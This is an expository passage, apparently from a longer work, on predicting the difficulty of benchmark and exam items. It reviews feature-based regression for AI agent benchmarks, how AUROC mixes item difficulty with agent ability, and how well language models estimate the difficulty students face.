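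In 2022 Martínez-Plumed and colleagues tried to predict item difficulty on 18 benchmarks, using results from between 10 and 2,310 AI systems on each. In 12 of the benchmarks, the items were rows of a table, such as measurements of a handwritten letter or of a logic problem. Random forests, which average many decision trees, predicted the difficulty of these items best. On items held out from training, their predictions had rank correlations of 0.65 to 0.90 with the fitted difficulties. On three sets of images, the best method's correlations were 0.83 to 0.96.

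The method failed on the other three benchmarks. The highest correlation was 0.12 on CIFAR-10 (small photographs), 0.18 on IMDb (film reviews) and 0.01 on SST-2 (also a test of judging sentiment). The regression's errors were about one and a half to two times as large as those from always guessing the average difficulty. IMDb and SST-2 had only 872 items each and results from 12 and 10 systems, so there was little to learn from. CIFAR-10 had 60,000 photographs and results from 156 systems, so a lack of data can't explain the failure there, and Martínez-Plumed and colleagues found no easy explanation.

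They also compared fitted difficulty with average error as the regression's target. The average correlation on the 12 tables was 0.79 for one-parameter difficulties and 0.65 for average error, so they recommend fitted difficulty. If every system attempted every item, the two targets differ only in spacing. Yet on one set of handwritten digits, the correlation dropped from 0.65 with fitted difficulty to −0.02 with average error. Spacing can affect what a regression learns, but it's hard to see how it could remove the correlation almost entirely. I wouldn't rely much on the size of the advantage until someone explains that case.

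### Agent benchmarks

Items for agents are more expensive to test, and their difficulty is harder to predict. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, used 5,230 items from 17 agent benchmarks in areas including coding, mathematics and web navigation. (A rollout is one full run of an agent on an item.) They estimated each item's difficulty from the results of 497 agent configurations, then standardised the estimates within each benchmark so that differences in difficulty between benchmarks could not improve a predictor's score.

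| Features | Rank correlation, familiar benchmarks | Rank correlation, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the description | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embeddings | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Token entropy | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All features together | 0.399 | 0.225 |

A benchmark counts as familiar if the regression trained on other items from it. In a separate comparison of regression methods, regressions using the full set of features picked the harder of two items about 68% of the time on familiar benchmarks and 60% on new ones. Guessing would give 50%. More flexible methods didn't close the gap between familiar and new benchmarks. A random forest did slightly better than a linear method on familiar benchmarks but much worse on new ones.

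*Token entropy* measures how unsure a language model is about the next piece of text. If the model gives each possible next token $v$ a probability $p(v)$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

The entropy of a model's next-token prediction is 0 when one token is certain, 0.33 when two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. Krsteski and Meyer had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning about each item. A small model, Qwen3-8B-Base, then read this reasoning, and they recorded the entropy of its predictions at every position. The average entropy was more informative when combined with the shape of the curve, such as whether uncertainty rises towards the end.

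For a short mathematics problem, 4,000 tokens of reasoning may come close to an attempt, so "before anyone attempts the item" is not quite accurate here. Still, Krsteski and Meyer estimate that the features would take only about 4 million tokens, compared with about 100 million for ten runs on each of 100 items.

These correlations are far lower than those from 2022. The earlier tables held hundreds or thousands of very similar items, and the regression that predicted the classifiers' errors used the same features as most of those classifiers. A description of a coding problem, by contrast, leaves out much of what an agent will run into.

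### How a good AUROC can hide bad difficulty estimates

Krsteski and Meyer point out that AUROC, which compares the predicted scores of successes and failures, mixes item difficulty with agent ability.

Suppose a strong agent solves nine of ten items and fails only the hardest, while a weak agent solves only the easiest. The ten successes and ten failures make 100 pairs of one success and one failure. A predictor that gives all ten items the same difficulty scores each attempt by the agent alone. It correctly ranks the 81 pairs in which the strong agent succeeded and the weak one failed. In 18 pairs the same agent made both attempts, and these ties count half. The predictor ranks the last pair wrongly, because the weak agent succeeded and the strong one failed. Its AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, although it has no information about the items. A predictor that ranks the items in exactly the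 wrong order would still score 0.81, as long as its predicted differences in difficulty are small compared with the gap in ability.

The same thing happens with real results. On the data from the 17 benchmarks, the fitted difficulties themselves reach an AUROC of 0.937, compared with 0.806 when every item is given its benchmark's average difficulty and 0.715 when all items are given the same difficulty.

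An AUROC for new items should therefore be compared with a baseline that ignores the items. Ge and colleagues provide one in their study of four coding benchmarks. The last column below uses difficulties fitted to all the results, including the ones being predicted, so it is a ceiling for the predictor's AUROC.

| Benchmark | Same difficulty for every item | Predicted from features | Fitted from results |
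|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |

The features are embeddings and a language model's ratings of each item on 15 criteria, such as how much specialist knowledge it requires. The language model is given the problem statement, the state of the code, the tests and a reference solution. The features close 30% to 54% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling.

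The extra material helps more on some benchmarks than on others. On SWE-bench Verified, using the ratings alone, the result rises from 0.786 with the problem statement to 0.845 with the full material. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 the difference is 0.01. On GSO, where agents must make programs faster, most of the gain disappears without the reference solution. Agents don't see that solution, and the evaluator has it only because a person has already solved the problem, so this method predicts difficulty before any *agent* attempts the item.

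To predict results on a benchmark that no agent has tried, Ge and colleagues first had to combine several leaderboards, which share few agents. They split an agent's ability into a part for the model, $\theta_m$, and a part for the scaffold, $\theta_s$:

$$P = \sigma(\theta_m + \theta_s - b_i)$$

Individual models and scaffolds recur across leaderboards much more often than particular combinations of them do. After training on the other three benchmarks, the best predictor scored 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro (baseline 0.571) and 0.743 on GSO (baseline 0.637), with ceilings of about 0.91. Ge and colleagues call such predictions a coarse first estimate, which seems right.

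Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, studied 45,769 repair problems that a single agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, had attempted about five times each. They predicted difficulty from 54 features that a program can calculate without a language model, and reached an AUROC of 0.863. Because there was only one agent, differences in ability between agents can't have inflated this figure. The most informative features were the number of separate places the correct repair changes and the size of the code base. The wording of the problem mattered more for items of medium difficulty.

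The problems come from two collections, so some of that AUROC could still come from identifying which collection an item belongs to. If the agent does better on one collection, features that distinguish the two will raise the AUROC, as benchmark averages did above.

### When agents do better or worse than predicted

A gap between predicted and observed difficulty can point to a faulty item. If agents fail much more often than predicted from the item's features, the item may be impossible to solve as set. If they fail much less often, they may have seen the solution in training (contamination).

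Krsteski and Meyer illustrate this with two items from SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had audited. OpenAI found that the first lacked necessary information, and agents solve it on 9% of attempts. OpenAI discussed the second as a case of contamination, and agents solve it on 72% of attempts. The observed difficulty is 1.46 standard deviations above the benchmark's average for the first item and 0.51 below it for the second. The predicted difficulty is 0.05 above average for both, so the observed values differ from the predictions by +1.41 and −0.56.

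The signs are as expected, but the predictor gave both items the same difficulty, so the success rates alone would have produced them too. The second gap is also unremarkable. With a correlation of about 0.4 between predicted and observed difficulty, gaps of around 0.9 are typical, and roughly a quarter of all items would be easier than predicted by at least as much as the second item. A high failure rate is already a useful warning. According to Krsteski and Meyer, the OpenAI audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 items that models often failed. To improve on that, a predictor would have to separate flawed items from merely hard ones, and two examples can't show that it does.

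### Whether language models can judge what students find hard

Exam boards have the same problem with new questions. Trying them out on candidates is slow and risks leaking them, so asking a language model to estimate their difficulty is appealing.

A model can provide both an estimate of how hard students will find a question and its own failure rate, which is the question's difficulty for the model. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured both for 21 models on four sets of exam questions with known results from students. The sets came from the United States medical licensing exam, a Cambridge test of English reading, and the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, a college admission test.

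Each model saw the question and its correct answer when estimating difficulty. Averaged over the four sets, the rank correlation with students' difficulty was 0.34 for GPT-5 and 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. The stronger models agreed more with each other than with the students, which suggests a shared misjudgement rather than random error. But some of the error was random, since the correlation rose to 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.51 for GPT-4.1 when Li and colleagues averaged each model's estimates over four prompts. Three of these prompts told the model to take the role of a student, one each for a weak, an average and a strong student.

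They then treated the 21 models as a class of students and fitted difficulties from their answers. On the medical questions, these difficulties correlated at only 0.13 with the students', compared with 0.36 for GPT-5's estimates. Most of the questions, including 70% of the third that students found hardest, were solved by at least 90% of the models, so the models' failures provided little information about difficulty. On SAT mathematics, the difficulties fitted from the models' answers correlated more strongly with the students' (0.39) than GPT-5's estimates did (0.25).

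A model's estimates of how hard items are for students are also weak predictors of its own failures. The AUROC for predicting a model's wrong answers from these estimates averaged 0.56, and 0.67 for GPT-5.

Results were similar for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) compared ten models' estimates with the official IRT difficulties of 1,031 questions. The best rank correlation was 0.37, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All the models underestimated the questions' difficulty, OpenAI's o3 by about 3 points on a scale from 1 to 10.

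Always guessing the average difficulty gave a smaller typical error (1.19 points) than any model, but it can't rank the questions. Adding a constant to o3's estimates roughly halved their error without changing their ranking. Brant and colleagues therefore report both error and ranking accuracy, and ranking accuracy is the one that matters for choosing between questions.

They also tested whether the models adjust their estimates to the population. Naming one of seven countries in the prompt, with a phrase such as "students in Finland", moved the average estimates by only about 0.35 points. For three of the four models tested, the shifts had no significant relation to how well each country's students read. The models seem to estimate difficulty for roughly the same generic student whichever country the prompt names.

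More capable models can underestimate difficulty more. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) had models sort reading and writing questions into easy, medium and hard. Of 65 hard questions, GPT-5.4 labelled 3 as hard and 37 as easy, while GPT-4.1 labelled 28 as hard. ConvBERT, a small language model trained on about 1,000 questions with known levels, agreed with the true levels better than either, scoring 0.625 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4.1 scored 0.578 at its best setting, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.197.

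Newer models may be better at this. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, report rank correlations for Claude Opus 5 of 0.443 on questions from the same medical licensing exam and 0.488 on an exam for physician assistants. The best system in a 2024 competition on the licensing exam reached 0.25. Opus 5's lead over GPT-5's 0.36 is less certain, because Xiong and colleagues tested on only 201 of the 667 questions. By a rough calculation, a model with a correlation of 0.44 picks the harder of two questions about 65% of the time.

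Smaller models that an exam board can run on its own computers did equally well when given the easier task of saying which of two items was harder, instead of rating each one. Xiong and colleagues turned these judgements into a scale with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of judging item $i$ harder than item $j$ is $\sigma(s_i - s_j)$. Predictions that combined the resulting scores $s$ with other features reached 0.447 and 0.494. Adding the models' own answers to the items helped only slightly.

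Xiong and colleagues also suggest why wording predicts the difficulty of medical questions so poorly. The question writers follow guidelines that forbid padding, misleading details and accidental hints, so the features of wording that might distinguish hard questions from easy ones vary little.

### One set of features, two populations

Al-Haque and Johnson conclude that the difficulty of a repair problem "is encoded in its structure". Wang and colleagues hold that difficulty "is not a mere textual property", because it also depends on who attempts the item. A regression like Al-Haque and Johnson's can succeed even if Wang and colleagues are right, because its weights are fitted to some population's results. Its success shows that items' features carry information about how that population performs.

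In the *Spelling Bee* puzzles, for example, word length affects some models far more than it affects people. A regression on people's results would give length a small weight, while a regression on those models' results would give it a large one. Both might predict well, but they would assign different difficulties to the same seven-letter word.

The population of agents also changes while an item's features stay the same. For item R in the earlier example, a predictor trained on the first agents' failure rates would still predict a failure rate of about 64%, although only 20% of the later agents fail it. If the later agents are more able but find the items hard in the same order, the evaluator only has to update the ability estimates. If they have improved especially at one kind of item, such as repairs scattered over many files, the old weights are wrong and she needs new results to estimate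 new ones.
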